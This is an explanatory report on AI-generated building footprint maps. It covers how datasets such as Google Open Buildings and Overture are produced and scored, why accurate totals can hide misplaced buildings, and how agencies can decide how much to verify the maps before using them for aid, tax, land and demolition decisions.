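# Human oversight of AI-generated building maps in disaster, land and population decisions

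## AI-generated building footprints and the decisions that rest on them

A building footprint is the outline of one building, stored as a closed shape (a polygon) whose corners have map coordinates. Surveyors and volunteers have long drawn footprints by hand, and AI models have now drawn billions of them from satellite images. Google's *Open Buildings*, one of the largest of these datasets, contains 1.8 billion outlines across Africa, South and South-East Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean.

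Much of that territory is data-scarce, meaning it lacks a current, reliable official map, census or land register to compare against. In these places, a footprint map may be the best evidence of where people live. Governments and aid agencies use it to estimate populations, map who lives within reach of a flood, and plan land registration. Nobody can look at all 1.8 billion outlines, so the people making these decisions have to choose what to check. Human oversight means the arrangements that let them check, correct, reject or limit the use of an AI output, before or after a decision. Most of it is verification, which means comparing footprints with better evidence, such as a sharper image, local knowledge or a field visit.

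### From satellite image to footprint

*Continental-Scale Building Detection from High Resolution Satellite Imagery* (Sirko, Kashubin and colleagues, 2021) describes how Google built the first version of its building dataset. To create training data, annotators outlined 1.75 million buildings by hand on about 100,000 satellite images of Africa, with pixels half a metre wide. The labelling rules excluded small outbuildings, such as grain stores, in family compounds. Where annotators could not see the boundaries between tightly packed houses, they marked the whole cluster as "dense buildings", and the team treated each cluster as an ordinary building in training. Some missing and merged buildings therefore result from these rules.

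A neural network trained on these examples then scores how likely each pixel in a new image is to belong to a building. Rocks and vegetation can score high, which produces a false footprint, a polygon that matches no real building. Houses of earth or thatch can blend into the ground and score low, which produces a missed building. Small buildings are harder to detect because they cover few pixels. The smallest buildings in Google's images are about six pixels across, and in an image with 3 m pixels, a house 9 m wide is only three pixels across.

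Next, software keeps the pixels that score above a cut-off and joins those that touch into one object. A thin line of misjudged pixels can change the count by merging two houses into one building or splitting a large roof into two. To reduce merging, Sirko and colleagues shrank each hand-drawn building by one pixel before training, so that the model learned to leave a gap, and then enlarged the model's results to compensate. In Cairo, the model still tended to split large buildings into several.

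The objects still have ragged edges, so another program traces their outlines and straightens them. In *GlobalBuildingAtlas*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a second network for part of this job by adding random noise to the corners and edges of known outlines and teaching the network to recover the clean version. The tidy outlines can mislead, because a rock that got through the earlier steps may come out with neat corners too. Mark Litwintschik's *Microsoft's 2026 Global ML Building Footprints* (marksblogg, 2026) reports that Microsoft's data included ships, shoreline rocks and an Algerian highway mapped as buildings, and at least six Albanian apartment blocks inside a single polygon. Litwintschik picked these examples and warns against reading them as a sign that such errors are widespread.

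A footprint can also have the right shape in the wrong place. Errors in correcting an image for terrain and camera angle can move an outline a few metres. The outlines of high-rise buildings can be misplaced too, because Google's model detects roofs, and in a slanted view a tower's roof appears some way from its base.

The last step is merging. Google ran its model over overlapping images of the same places and got 36 billion polygons. Software grouped the overlapping polygons and kept the best, judged by the detection's confidence score and the quality of the image, which left 516 million. It could presumably choose an older, clearer image over a newer, hazier one, and in some places the most recent image available to Google was several years old. Where the image is old, the map shows houses that have gone and lacks newer ones. Users cannot easily spot this from the data because, as *TEMPO*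 (Glazer, Hacheme and colleagues, 2025) points out, neither Google nor Microsoft gives a date for each building.

Some producers also merge whole datasets. Overture Maps' *Buildings Guide* describes how Overture, an open map-data foundation, ranks its sources. OpenStreetMap, the world map that volunteers edit, ranks first, so a person's edit overrides a machine's outline. Machine-made footprints fill the remaining gaps.

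### The main products

Microsoft's method also converts pixels into polygons, according to the European Environment Agency's catalogue record *Microsoft Building Footprints* (2025). Decision-makers are most likely to encounter the five products below.

| Product | Made from | Image dates | Buildings | Count given by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Open Buildings | AI detection in 50 cm satellite images; no coverage of Europe or North America north of Mexico | Before May 2023, when the model ran | 1.8 billion | Google |
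| Microsoft footprints | AI detection in Bing Maps images | 2014–2024 | 1.4 billion | European Environment Agency |
| OpenStreetMap | Mainly volunteers' mapping | Mixed | About 662 million | Overture Maps |
| Overture Maps | OpenStreetMap, other community and official data, then Google, Microsoft and an East Asian dataset | Mixed; new release monthly | 2.3 billion (October 2024 release) | Glazer and colleagues |
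| Global Building Atlas | Existing datasets, plus AI detection in 3 m images | 2019 for its own detections; 2014–2021 overall | 2.75 billion | Zhu and colleagues |

Building counts go out of date quickly and depend on which extract is used. Zhu and colleagues' preprint reports only 0.45 billion buildings in OpenStreetMap. Microsoft rebuilt and republished its whole dataset in January 2026, and Overture Maps' *2026-11-18 release notes* (2026) report 10.3 million more buildings than the month before.

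The five products also overlap, because Overture and the Global Building Atlas both contain outlines from Google, Microsoft and OpenStreetMap. If an official finds the same house in Google's data and in Overture, both outlines may come from a single detection, and a rock mistaken for a house could appear in both too. Google left out sensitive places, including conflict zones, to protect the people there, so a blank area in its data is not necessarily empty land.

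### Polygons and grids

Other products divide the land into square cells instead of outlining buildings, and give one number for each cell, usually the share of it that buildings cover. The Global Human Settlement Layer (GHSL), from the European Commission, does this for cells 100 m wide. TEMPO, from Microsoft researchers, estimates building density and height every quarter in cells of about 38 m, though its public worldwide files are coarser and cover only single quarters.

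A user can always add building polygons up into a grid, as *Global Building Area Estimation Products* (Lahrichi, Allabadi and colleagues, 2026) notes. The Nigerian planning tool in *OpenHamoye* (2026) does this with Google's footprints, calculating the number of buildings, their total area and their average size for each square kilometre. But a user cannot recover the polygons from the grid. A cell recorded only as 20% built might hold one warehouse or forty huts.

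Grids make it easier to track change over time. Each TEMPO layer belongs to a known quarter, so a planner can watch a settlement grow. But a layer's date may be later than the images behind it. GHSL's 2020 layer is a projection from earlier observations, the last of which date from 2018. Lahrichi and colleagues explain that the projection adds growth and keeps the settlements already observed, so a neighbourhood that a flood destroyed in 2019 would still appear on the map.

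### Scoring a map of ten houses

Four measures recur in almost every test of these products, and a small invented village is enough to define them. It has ten houses, each 10 m by 10 m. The map of the village has eight polygons:

- Six polygons sit closely on six houses.
- One polygon outlines a rock.
- One polygon covers two neighbouring houses and the 1 m gap between them.

Two houses with earth-coloured roofs have no polygon.

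To score the map, an assessor needs reference data, meaning better evidence of where the houses are, and a rule for what counts as a match. The usual rule uses intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover together. Identical outlines score 1, and outlines that do not overlap score 0. A common threshold for a match is 0.5. The polygon over the two neighbours covers 210 m² and shares 100 m² with each house, so its IoU with either is 100/210, or about 0.48, and it matches neither.

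That leaves six matches, and the other measures follow:

- **Precision** is the share of mapped footprints that match a real building: 6 of 8, or 0.75.
- **Completeness**, which many papers call recall, is the share of real buildings that have a matching footprint: 6 of 10, or 0.60.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. A map that correctly outlined one building in the village and drew nothing else would have a precision of 1 and a completeness of 0.1, but an F1 of only 0.18.

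The merged polygon counts as three errors, one false footprint and two missed buildings, even though people do live under it. An outline with the right shape can also count as an error if it is in the wrong position. If a perfect outline of a 10 m square house is shifted 2 m east, the outline and the house share 80 m² of the 120 m² they cover together, an IoU of 0.67, which still passes. A 4 m shift lowers the IoU to 0.43, which counts as one false footprint and one missed building even though the model found the house. For a hut 5 m wide, a 2 m shift is enough to do the same. A 4 m shift is acceptable for counting households but not for drawing a plot boundary.

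Scores from different studies are comparable only if the studies used the same scoring rules. *A Comparative Assessment of Global Building and Settlement Datasets* (Balogun, Gevaert and colleagues, 2026), a World Bank benchmark of seven products, required an IoU of 0.5 for most of its reference data but 0.25 for one set, and left out every polygon smaller than 20 m². The reference data can also be wrong. When Sirko and colleagues looked into poor results in rural Sierra Leone and Mozambique, they found that human labellers had overlooked some lone buildings in nearly empty images, so correct detections of those buildings counted as errors.

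### Who decides, and who bears the cost

Population estimation is the most common use. A statistics office, health ministry or aid agency that has only an old census, or none, estimates how many people live in an area from the number or size of its buildings. Google suggests using its building data for this and for planning vaccination campaigns. An agency that gets the number wrong loses some money and credibility, but people in a hamlet the map missed may get too few vaccine doses or no visit from the vaccination team.

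Disaster risk mapping overlays building footprints on a hazard map to find exposure, meaning the buildings and people that a flood, for example, could reach. Civil protection agencies and development banks mostly need totals for a district or river basin, while insurers assess individual houses. Overture's data already feeds a service that gives insurers flood-risk metrics for individual buildings, according to the Linux Foundation's *Overture Maps Foundation Releases General Availability of its Open Maps Datasets*. An outline a few metres out of place barely affects a district total, but at the edge of a flood zone it could change an owner's premium or leave residents unaware of a real danger.

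Cadastral planning concerns the cadastre, the official register of land parcels and their holders. A land agency can use footprints to estimate how many plots an area has and to decide where to send its surveyors. Using them as evidence of who holds what is harder to justify, because a footprint shows a roof but not where the plot ends or who has a right to it. Google's data also omits the type of building. Balogun and colleagues say that their benchmark does not establish that any of these products is suitable for cadastral work, which needs authoritative local verification. An error in the register affects a particular household, perhaps one whose home the map has joined to the neighbour's, and can last as long as the register does.

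An insurer bears part of the financial loss from its own mistakes. In most of the other cases, an official accepts the map but a family bears the loss, and the family may never learn that a map was involved. That is a good reason not to let officials choose how much to check based only on their own convenience.

### The producer's checks and the user's

Producers check their data. Google tests its model on images held back from training and publishes a confidence score with each outline. Overture removes buildings that lie in water and machine-made outlines too small to be likely buildings, then checks the rest against automatic validation rules. But the coverage of such checks is uneven. Zhu and colleagues tested their atlas in 28 cities and had no reference data for Africa, where it maps about 540 million buildings. They argue from their results in South America that the African results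 "would likely be acceptable". South America is also the only region where their footprints did not outperform rival products, so a ministry in Africa should treat that claim as a guess until it has checked the footprints itself.

Even a thorough producer assesses only how good the dataset is overall across the places tested. The user needs to know whether it is good enough for a specific decision in a specific district today. The producer cannot settle that, because it does not know what the decision is. Google comes close to acknowledging this by advising human review, with local knowledge where possible, before anyone adds its outlines to OpenStreetMap, and by disclaiming liability in its licence terms for any damages from using the data.

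Overture Maps' *2026-04-15 release notes* (2026) record a routine clean-up that removed about 98 million small building features from Google and a dataset on the research repository Zenodo. Overture uses such filters because small detections often turn out to be shipping containers, car ports or solar panels, and it accepts that some real buildings will be removed too. Losing those buildings matters little for a background map on a phone, but an aid agency counting one-room shelters could miss the buildings it needs to count.

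## Why an accurate total can hide wrong buildings

Suppose a district has 1,000 houses and its map shows 1,000 footprints. A health ministry that needs only the number of houses gets the right answer. But when an assessor compares the footprints with the houses, only 460 match. The other 540 footprints match no house, and 540 houses have no footprint. The total is right only because the false footprints and missed houses cancel out.

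The ministry may not mind, since it needs only the total, but a land agency that opens a file for each footprint could find that more than half of its files are wrong.

### How matches drop out of the count

The count ratio is the number of mapped buildings divided by the number of real ones. A ratio of 1 is a perfect count, and 1.2 means 20% too many. Suppose a map has P footprints, the district has H houses, and the assessor finds M matches. If each footprint can match only one house, and each house only one footprint, then:

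- Precision = M / P
- Completeness = M / H
- Completeness / precision = (M / H) / (M / P) = P / H = count ratio

Dividing completeness by precision gives the number of mapped polygons per real house, because the number of matches cancels. The total is therefore correct whenever precision and completeness are equal, whether both are 0.9 or both are 0.1. In the invented village of ten houses, completeness is 0.60 and precision is 0.75, so the result is 0.8, the same as eight polygons divided by ten houses.

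A better map can therefore give a worse count. A map with a precision of 0.72 and a completeness of 0.93 includes nearly every house but has 29% too many footprints. Even a map with a high F1 can give a wrong count. F1 equals 2M / (P + H), where M is the number of footprints matched to houses, P is the number of footprints on the map and H is the number of houses. Because M cannot be larger than P or H, the count at an F1 of 0.9 can be anywhere from 18% too low to 22% too high. At an F1 of 0.46, as in the district of 1,000 houses, it could be anywhere from 70% too low to 235% too high.

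### What a failed match can mean

Some of the 540 unmatched footprints may be real houses mapped slightly out of place. A 10 m square house mapped 4 m to one side falls below the usual IoU threshold of 0.5, even though the count and the built area are both correct.

If a square building of width w is mapped with a sideways shift of d, its IoU is (w − d) / (w + d), which falls below 0.5 once the shift is more than a third of the width. The limit is 10 m for a warehouse 30 m wide, but only about 1.7 m for a hut 5 m wide. *Rethinking Intersection Over Union for Small Object Detection in Few-Shot Regime* (2023) notes that a shift of a few pixels can greatly reduce a small object's IoU even though a person would still call the detection good.

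Some assessors lower the threshold for this reason. *The SpaceNet Multi-Temporal Urban Development Challenge* (Van Etten and Hogan, 2021) describes a competition to track buildings through monthly satellite images with 4 m pixels. The competition used a threshold of 0.25, down from 0.5 in earlier contests in the series, because the buildings covered so few pixels. At 0.25, the 10 m house passes with a shift of up to 6 m. Lowering the threshold can raise a map's precision and completeness without changing its outlines.

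Other mistakes affect the totals differently. The table below applies a threshold of 0.5 to houses 10 m square.

| What the map contains | How it scores | Count | Built area |
|---|---|---|---|
| A house 4 m out of place | 1 false, 1 missed | Right | Right |
| A house in the right place, but drawn 15 m wide and 15 m long | 1 false, 1 missed | Right | 125% too high |
| One polygon over two houses and the 1 m gap between them | 1 false, 2 missed | 1 instead of 2 | 5% too high |
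| A house-sized rock outlined as a house, and a real house missing elsewhere | 1 false, 1 missed | Right | Right |

*Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) calls the score for a merged pair "a very strict penalty". The shifted house and the mapped rock are harder to tell apart because they have the same scores and totals. A vaccination team sent to the shifted footprint would still find the family, but a team sent to the rock would find nobody, and the family in the house missing from the map would get no visit.

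A test in Ireland suggests that the harmless kind of failure can be common. Niroshan and Carswell (2025), in *Evaluating GeoAI-Generated Data for Maintaining VGI Maps*, compared footprints from two AI models with those of the national mapping agency. Neither model missed a building entirely, but where one footprint corresponded to one official building, the average IoU was only 0.61 for one model and 0.55 for the other. Individual scores varied widely, so a threshold of 0.5 would probably fail many footprints of buildings that the models had found. The count of missed buildings may be too low, because the researchers used the coordinates of the AI footprints to retrieve the official ones.

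### The World Bank benchmark

In their benchmark, Balogun and colleagues measured both kinds of accuracy in the same places. They compared seven products with reference footprints in 135 study areas, many in poorer countries. The reference footprints came from humanitarian mapping campaigns, World Bank projects, the competition data that Van Etten and Hogan describe, and a University of Edinburgh dataset of informal settlements in Cape Town.

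For the three polygon products, software matched each reference building to the mapped footprint that overlapped it best, if their IoU reached the threshold, and used each footprint at most once. It then totalled the number and area of all mapped footprints, matched or not, and compared these totals with the reference. The aggregate bias is the difference as a percentage of the reference total. A bias of +10% in built area means the map shows 10% more built area than the reference.

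The other four products are grids, so the researchers compared cells instead of buildings. They counted a cell as built if buildings covered at least 20 m² of it. For every product, they scored each city and reported the median score, so that the largest cities would not dominate the results.

3D-GloBFP is a worldwide set of building footprints and heights for about 2020. Google Open Buildings Temporal is a yearly grid made from free Sentinel-2 satellite images. WSF Tracker, from the German Aerospace Center and the company MindEarth, maps settled land every six months.

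| Product | What the test matched | Precision | Completeness | F1 | Bias in built area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overture Maps | Buildings | 0.720 | 0.926 | 0.786 | +9.3% |
| Global Building Atlas | Buildings | 0.533 | 0.721 | 0.564 | +12.4% |
| 3D-GloBFP | Buildings | 0.462 | 0.449 | 0.458 | −4.5% |
| WSF Tracker | 100 m cells | 0.888 | 0.974 | 0.904 | +184.5% |
| TEMPO | 100 m cells | 0.703 | 0.995 | 0.821 | +14.6% |
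| GHSL | 100 m cells | 0.727 | 0.978 | 0.813 | +54.4% |
| Google Open Buildings Temporal | 100 m cells | 0.651 | 0.995 | 0.782 | +16.5% |

Among the polygon products, 3D-GloBFP had the lowest F1 but the most accurate total area. It resembles the district of 1,000 houses, with more than half of its footprints unmatched in the median city and about as many missed buildings as false ones. Overture was much better at finding individual buildings but had too many footprints, with a median count ratio of 1.163. The ratio for 3D-GloBFP was 0.904, which is closer to the correct value of 1.

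Within any one city, the count ratio equals completeness divided by precision. These median ratios do not exactly fit that formula because the median count ratio, median completeness and median precision can each come from a different city. For Overture, dividing median completeness by median precision gives 1.29.

In the benchmark, the 3D-GloBFP footprints that matched had a median IoU of only 0.582, so many of them passed narrowly. Others probably failed narrowly, which may help explain why so many failed. These would be real houses drawn in slightly the wrong place or shape. Overture's matched footprints had a median IoU of 0.965, but that figure may be too high because some of the reference data comes from OpenStreetMap volunteers, whose outlines Overture also contains.

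A median bias near zero is also weak evidence that the total is accurate in any particular city. About half of the cities had a bias above the median and half below it, so the median can be −4.5% even if the total is 40% too high in one city and 50% too low in another. A ministry that picks 3D-GloBFP for its accurate total therefore still needs to find out the bias in its own district.

### How WSF Tracker came both first and last

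WSF Tracker had the highest F1 in the benchmark and by far the largest bias. This is possible because F1 depends on which cells contain buildings, while bias depends on how much building they contain.

Under the benchmark's rule, a cell 100 m wide (10,000 m²) counts as built if it contains at least 20 m² of building, so a single hut counts as much as a block of flats. WSF Tracker is good at finding such cells. But its data consists of 10 m pixels, and according to DLR and MindEarth's data description, *WSF Tracker*, each pixel holds only a code for the date it became built-up, or a zero. The data does not record how much of each pixel is building, so anyone who adds up the built-up pixels to get an area counts the full 100 m² for each.

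A 10 m square house rarely lines up with the map's 10 m pixels. If it sits where four pixels meet and the map marks all four as built-up, the house adds 400 m² to the total instead of 100 m², but the 100 m cell around it still scores as correct.

Yards probably add to the excess. In *Outlining where humans live, the World Settlement Footprint 2015*, Marconcini, Metz-Marconcini and colleagues (2020) tested an earlier map in the same series against 900,000 small cells that people had labelled from sharper images. They tried three definitions of settlement: buildings alone, buildings and their enclosed lots, and buildings, lots, roads and paved surfaces. In most tests, the map fitted best when the definition included buildings and lots. The earlier map relied partly on images with 30 m pixels, so its errors may not carry over exactly to WSF Tracker, which uses sharper images.

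In the World Bank benchmark, WSF Tracker showed about 2.8 m² of built-up land for every 1 m² of building. When Balogun and colleagues scored it on 10 m cells instead, where surplus pixels count as errors, its F1 fell from 0.904 to 0.568. They also made an exploratory estimate of the number of buildings by dividing the built-up area by the average size of a real building, and the result was about 2.6 times too high. A population estimate that multiplied this count by a fixed number of people per building would be too high by the same factor.

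ESA's *Tracking urban expansion in hazard-prone areas* (2026) presents WSF Tracker as a way to follow where and when settlements grow, for example into flood-prone suburbs of Hanoi. Including yards is reasonable for that purpose because they are part of the settlement, but it would be a mistake to treat the map's area as floor or roof area.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

The district of 1,000 houses had a perfect total by luck. Large totals can also be accurate more dependably, because random errors tend to cancel.

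Suppose a model's estimate of a building's area is typically off by 40%, too high as often as too low. If the buildings are similar in size and their errors are independent, the typical error of the total is 40% divided by the square root of the number of buildings. That is 4% for 100 buildings and 0.4% for 10,000.

Now suppose the model also draws every building 10% too large, perhaps because it includes a strip of shadow. Adding more buildings does not shrink this error, because every building is wrong in the same direction. The total is 10% too high whether there are 100 buildings or 10,000.

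On a single building, the shared 10% error is hard to notice beside a random error of 40%. In the total for 16 buildings the two are equal, and in larger totals the shared error is bigger. At 10,000 buildings, it is nearly all the error that remains. An official who looks closely at a few outlines could easily worry about the random errors and miss the shared one.

Real errors usually lie between these extremes. Buildings in one village often share a roof material, and the same hazy image may cover all of them, so if the model misjudges one, it is more likely to misjudge its neighbours. Even if the correlation between the errors of any two buildings is only 0.05 (where 0 means no connection and 1 means identical errors), a typical error of 40% per building leaves an error of about 9% in the total. Adding more buildings from the same area barely reduces it.

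The test of four products by Lahrichi and colleagues shows how much cancels in practice. They compared the mapped built area with 1.49 million buildings that analysts had outlined by hand, using cells 77 m wide. For each product they added up the errors of all the cells, treating too much and too little alike, and compared this sum with the error in the total:

- **TEMPO:** the cell errors came to 34% of the true built area, but the total was only 7% too low.
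- **Global Building Atlas:** the cell errors also came to 34%, and the total was 12% too low.
- **Overture Maps:** the cell errors came to 40%, and the total was 20% too low.

About four fifths of TEMPO's error therefore cancelled, but only half of Overture's did. Part of the shortfall may come from the reference data, because the analysts outlined every visible part of a building. Including the facades can make a tall building look larger than its footprint.

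Bias also varies between regions, and regional biases can cancel in a larger total. Overture's total was 20% too low overall, but 37% too low in Asia and 0.4% too high in Africa. A user who scaled up all of Overture's figures to correct the overall shortfall would make the African total 26% too high. GHSL's total was about 25% too high overall, but 131% too high in Africa.

### Errors of quantity and errors of place

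Overture's total for Africa was nearly perfect, but its buildings were not all in the right cells. Lahrichi and colleagues measured this with R², which is 1 if the map gives every cell its true built area and 0 if it does no better than giving every cell the average. Overture scored 0.62 in Africa, while TEMPO scored 0.76 even though its total was 14% too high. An agency dividing vaccine among small areas might therefore do better with TEMPO.

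Overture's African total may also be accurate partly by chance. The reference images date from 2010 to 2020 and the Overture data from February 2026, so houses built after the images were taken could have offset older ones missing from Overture.

For comparison, Lahrichi and colleagues also included an extreme case, a map that gives every cell the true average built area. Its total is exactly right, but its cell errors add up to about 160% of the true built area. The errors can exceed 100% because each misplaced square metre counts twice, once in the cell that wrongly has it and once in the cell that lacks it.

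Pontius and Millones (2011), in *Death to Kappa*, proposed two measures that separate these problems. Quantity disagreement is the part of the error that comes from having too many or too few built cells. Allocation disagreement is the part that comes from having them in the wrong places. For a grid of N cells, they are:

- Quantity disagreement = |false cells − missed cells| / N
- Allocation disagreement = 2 × (the smaller of false cells and missed cells) / N

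Quantity disagreement and allocation disagreement add up to the share of cells that are wrong. Suppose a district has 100 cells, 30 of them built, and two maps of it are each 90% correct. The first map misses ten built cells and adds no false ones, so its total is a third too low. It has a quantity disagreement of 10% and no allocation disagreement. The second map misses five built cells and marks five empty ones as built, so its total is correct. It has an allocation disagreement of 10% and no quantity disagreement.

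Pontius makes the same comparison in the lecture slides *Best Practices for Classification Accuracy Metrics* and says that a map with only allocation errors is perfect for estimating the quantity. Pontius also warns that a blank map can score higher than a useful one on percent correct. If only three cells in 100 are built and a map puts all three in the wrong place, it is 94% correct, while a map with no buildings is 97% correct.

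Balogun and colleagues calculated both measures for the grid products and found that cell size had a large effect. On 10 m cells, allocation made up 31% of the disagreement for WSF Tracker and 28% for Google Open Buildings Temporal. On 100 m cells, these shares fell to 17% and 1%. A building mapped 15 m out of place usually falls in the wrong 10 m cell but often stays in the right 100 m cell. Larger cells therefore remove small location errors, which is reasonable if the user needs only the coarser detail.

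Quantity disagreement measures how far a grid is from the correct number of cells that contain any building. On 100 m cells, WSF Tracker gets that number nearly right, so it had the lowest quantity disagreement of the four grids, 6.6% of cells, even though its built area was 184.5% too high.

### Choosing a measure for the decision

No single pass mark can cover all these uses. In his slides, Pontius calls the common rule that a map should be at least 85% correct "absurd", because it has no connection to what anyone wants to know. In *A call to interpret disagreement components during classification assessment*, Pontius, Francis and Millones (2025) found that authors still often declare a map acceptable because it passes an arbitrary threshold. They analysed 200 articles that cited *Death to Kappa*, and only half used the two measures that paper recommends.

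Balogun and colleagues suggest that population and exposure estimates may put accurate totals first, while work on infrastructure and the layout of settlements needs outlines that fit. The choice depends on what the user will do with the result:

| What the user needs to know | What to measure | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How many buildings, or how much built area, this district has | Count ratio or area bias in this district | F1, or a median bias from other places |
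| Roughly where in the district the buildings are | Errors per cell, with cells about the size of the area one team will cover | The district total |
| Whether this building exists and its outline is right | Precision, completeness and outline fit, then a check of the building itself | The district total, or an F1 for 100 m cells |

A health ministry can use the district total to decide how much vaccine to order, but it needs to know the errors in each map cell before it divides the doses among its teams.

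Even a good precision score is not enough for decisions about a single house. In a town with 20,000 footprints and a precision of 0.95, about 1,000 footprints match no building, and the score does not show which ones. An official therefore needs evidence about a particular house before taxing or registering it.

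## Deciding whether to verify before use

The town with 20,000 footprints could use its map to publish a count of buildings or to send a tax bill for each one. Checking every footprint would waste money if the town only published the count, but sending bills without checking any would be unfair to people billed for buildings that do not exist.

An official can work out how much to check by asking five questions in this order:

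1. Does the decision concern an area or a named building? For an area, a sample can show how far off the total is. For a named building, someone has to look at that building.
2. Can the agency undo the decision? A vaccination team can return to a village next week, but nobody can give a family back a demolished house. If the agency cannot undo the decision, it should check first, even if checking seems to cost more than it saves.
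3. Who loses if a footprint is false, and who loses if a building is missing? On a tax roll, a false footprint hurts whoever gets the bill, while a missing building costs the council revenue. On an aid list, a false footprint wastes supplies, while a missing building can leave a family with nothing.
4. What does delay cost? In the days after a flood it may cost lives. A land register that has waited ten years can usually wait another month.
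5. Does better evidence exist, and can the agency get it in time? It might be a newer image, a list of households or a person who lives there. Without any of these, the agency cannot verify the map and has to limit what it uses the map for.

Suppose an agency wants to give cash to every household in a flooded valley and plans to use the building footprints as its list. The decision concerns individual buildings. The agency can add a missed family later but will struggle to recover money paid for a house that does not exist. Each week of delay harms the households, and village leaders have their own household lists. The agency could therefore pay at once wherever the map and a village list agree, and send someone to check the rest, including houses that appear only on a list.

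### When to check every footprint

For decisions about individual buildings, an agency can compare the cost of checking with the losses that checking prevents. Four quantities matter:

- e is the share of footprints with an error that would cause a loss.
- L is the average loss from one such error.
- c is the chance that a check catches the error in time.
- k is the cost of checking one footprint.

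Without checks, the expected loss per footprint is e × L. With checks, the agency pays k and still suffers the errors that the checks miss, so the expected cost is k + e × L × (1 − c). Checking every footprint is cheaper when:

e × L × c > k

The break-even error rate is k / (L × c), where k is the cost of checking one footprint, L is the cost of a harmful error and c is the share of errors a check catches. If a check costs $0.10, an error costs $50 and a check catches 80% of errors, the break-even rate is 0.10 / (50 × 0.8) = 0.25%, or one harmful error in 400 footprints. In a town with 20,000 footprints, that is 50 errors. Checking every footprint costs $2,000 and catches 40 of them, which saves $2,000.

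These amounts are illustrative, and the answer changes a great deal with them:

| Cost of a check | Loss per error | Chance of catching it | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $50 | 80% | 0.25% |
| $0.10 | $50 | 40% | 0.5% |
| $0.10 | $5 | 80% | 2.5% |
| $0.10 | $5,000 | 80% | 0.0025% |
| $5 (a field visit) | $50 | 95% | 10.5% |
| $5 (a field visit) | $5,000 | 95% | 0.11% |

Current maps probably have error rates well above 0.25%. Even for Overture, the most precise polygon product in the World Bank benchmark, 28% of footprints had no match in the median city. Many of these may be real houses mapped slightly out of place, which would do no harm on an aid list. But if only one in ten of the unmatched footprints caused a loss, the harmful error rate would still be 2.8%. At a loss of $50 per error, a check that catches 80% of errors would be worth up to $1.12 per footprint.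 Checking each building in an image for $0.10 would be worth the cost, but visiting each one for $5 would not.

The loss from an error has to include the household's costs. Suppose a wrong tax bill costs the council $2 in paperwork and the resident $48 in travel and lost work. If the council counts only its own $2, its break-even error rate is 6.25%, so it would not check a map with a 3% error rate. In a town with 20,000 footprints, it would save $2,000 in checking costs while 600 residents lost a total of $28,800. That total understates the harm to the poorest residents, because $48 is 16 days' income for someone who earns $3 a day.

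The rule also assumes that reviewers never reject a correct footprint. If they wrongly reject 1% of correct footprints, and each mistake costs a family $50 in aid, the break-even error rate rises from 0.25% to about 1.5%, and checking a map with a lower error rate than that does more harm than good.

Reviewers can't find missed buildings by checking the mapped footprints, because a missed building has no footprint on the map. They have to search the land square by square. If searching a square costs $1, each missed building costs $50 and reviewers find 80% of them, searching saves money when there is more than one missed building per 40 squares.

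### Why totals need a different rule

The break-even rule counts each error as a separate loss. But errors in opposite directions cancel in a total, so correcting only some of them can make the total less accurate.

In the district of 1,000 houses, suppose that all 540 unmatched footprints are rocks and other false detections. If reviewers examined every footprint and deleted the false ones, the count would fall from the correct total of 1,000 to 460, which is 54% too low. Reviewers who look only at mapped footprints would not find the houses that the map missed.

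A ministry that needs a total needs to know the map's bias, which a random sample can reveal if it includes land the map shows as empty. In a town with 20,000 footprints, checking 400 at random would cost $40. If about 10% are false, the sample would usually estimate that share to within 3 percentage points. A sample of map squares could similarly be used to estimate how many buildings the map missed. Checking the other 19,600 footprints would cost $1,960 and only make the estimate of the false share more precise.

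The value of the extra precision depends on the decision. A ministry that orders 15% more vaccine than it expects to need would place almost the same order if its population estimate moved by 3%. But if a district qualifies for a second clinic at 50,000 people and the estimate is 50,400, a 3% error could change whether it qualifies, and a larger sample would be worth paying for.

### When there is no time to check

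An agency that cannot wait to check a building map before using it can often check it afterwards. Checking costs about the same before or after use, so the benefit of checking first is avoiding harm that could not be repaired after a later check.

Suppose a relief agency has 5,000 building footprints in a flooded area, and 3% of them have errors that would cost $50 each. A check that catches 80% of these 150 errors would prevent $6,000 in losses. If a check a week later could still recover half of that, checking first saves only $3,000 more. The agency should then wait only if the delay does less than $3,000 of harm, which is unlikely when families have no clean water. A later check cannot undo a demolition, and delaying one usually does little harm, so it makes sense to check first.

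If an agency acts before the map is checked, it should take only steps that it can correct later, and record which ones relied on the map. It should label the map, and every figure taken from it, with the dataset's release date, the words "not checked locally", the name of the person responsible and a deadline for the check. Missing the deadline should have a consequence, such as staff no longer using the map for new decisions. Otherwise a provisional figure can easily become permanent, because people copy numbers into budgets without the warning.

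Even in an emergency, someone can usually spend an hour looking at a few dozen random map squares. An hour is too short to measure the error rate, but it may be enough to notice that a whole neighbourhood is missing.

### The least check for each decision

The table below applies the five questions to ten common decisions. Its minimums are judgements, and an agency with good evidence should do more.

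| Decision | Least check before use | Main harm if the map is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing national building statistics | A random sample from every region, with the error range published beside the total | Poor planning until the next release |
| Ordering vaccine for a district | A random sample from that district, including land the map shows as empty | Too few doses |
| Dividing the doses among villages | The district sample, plus a comparison with local lists of settlements | A hamlet gets none |
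| Estimating flood exposure in a river basin | A random sample from inside the flood zone | Money goes to the wrong defences |
| Sending the first relief after a disaster | An hour's look for gross failures, an "unchecked" label and a date for a proper sample | Teams lose time or overlook a settlement |
| Planning where land surveyors go | A small sample, since the surveyors will check the rest on site | Wasted trips |
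| Setting a tax bill or flood premium for one house | A look at that building in a recent image, and a chance for the owner to object before paying | The owner overpays |
| Refusing aid because the map shows no house | A visit, or confirmation from someone local | A family goes without |
| Making an entry in the land register | A site visit with the holder and the neighbours | A dispute that can last for decades |
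| Issuing a demolition notice | A site visit, confirmation by a second official, and time for the occupants to object | A family loses its home |

The same map can support one decision but not the opposite one. For example, adding a family to an aid list because the map shows a building footprint risks wasting one parcel, but current maps miss too many small houses to justify removing a family because no footprint appears.

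### Places with no other map

A relief worker might object that this advice suits places that already have good maps. Where no other map exists, the choice is between an unchecked map and no map, and people go without help while someone looks for a better image. A strict rule to verify first would harm poor places most, because they have the least evidence to verify against.

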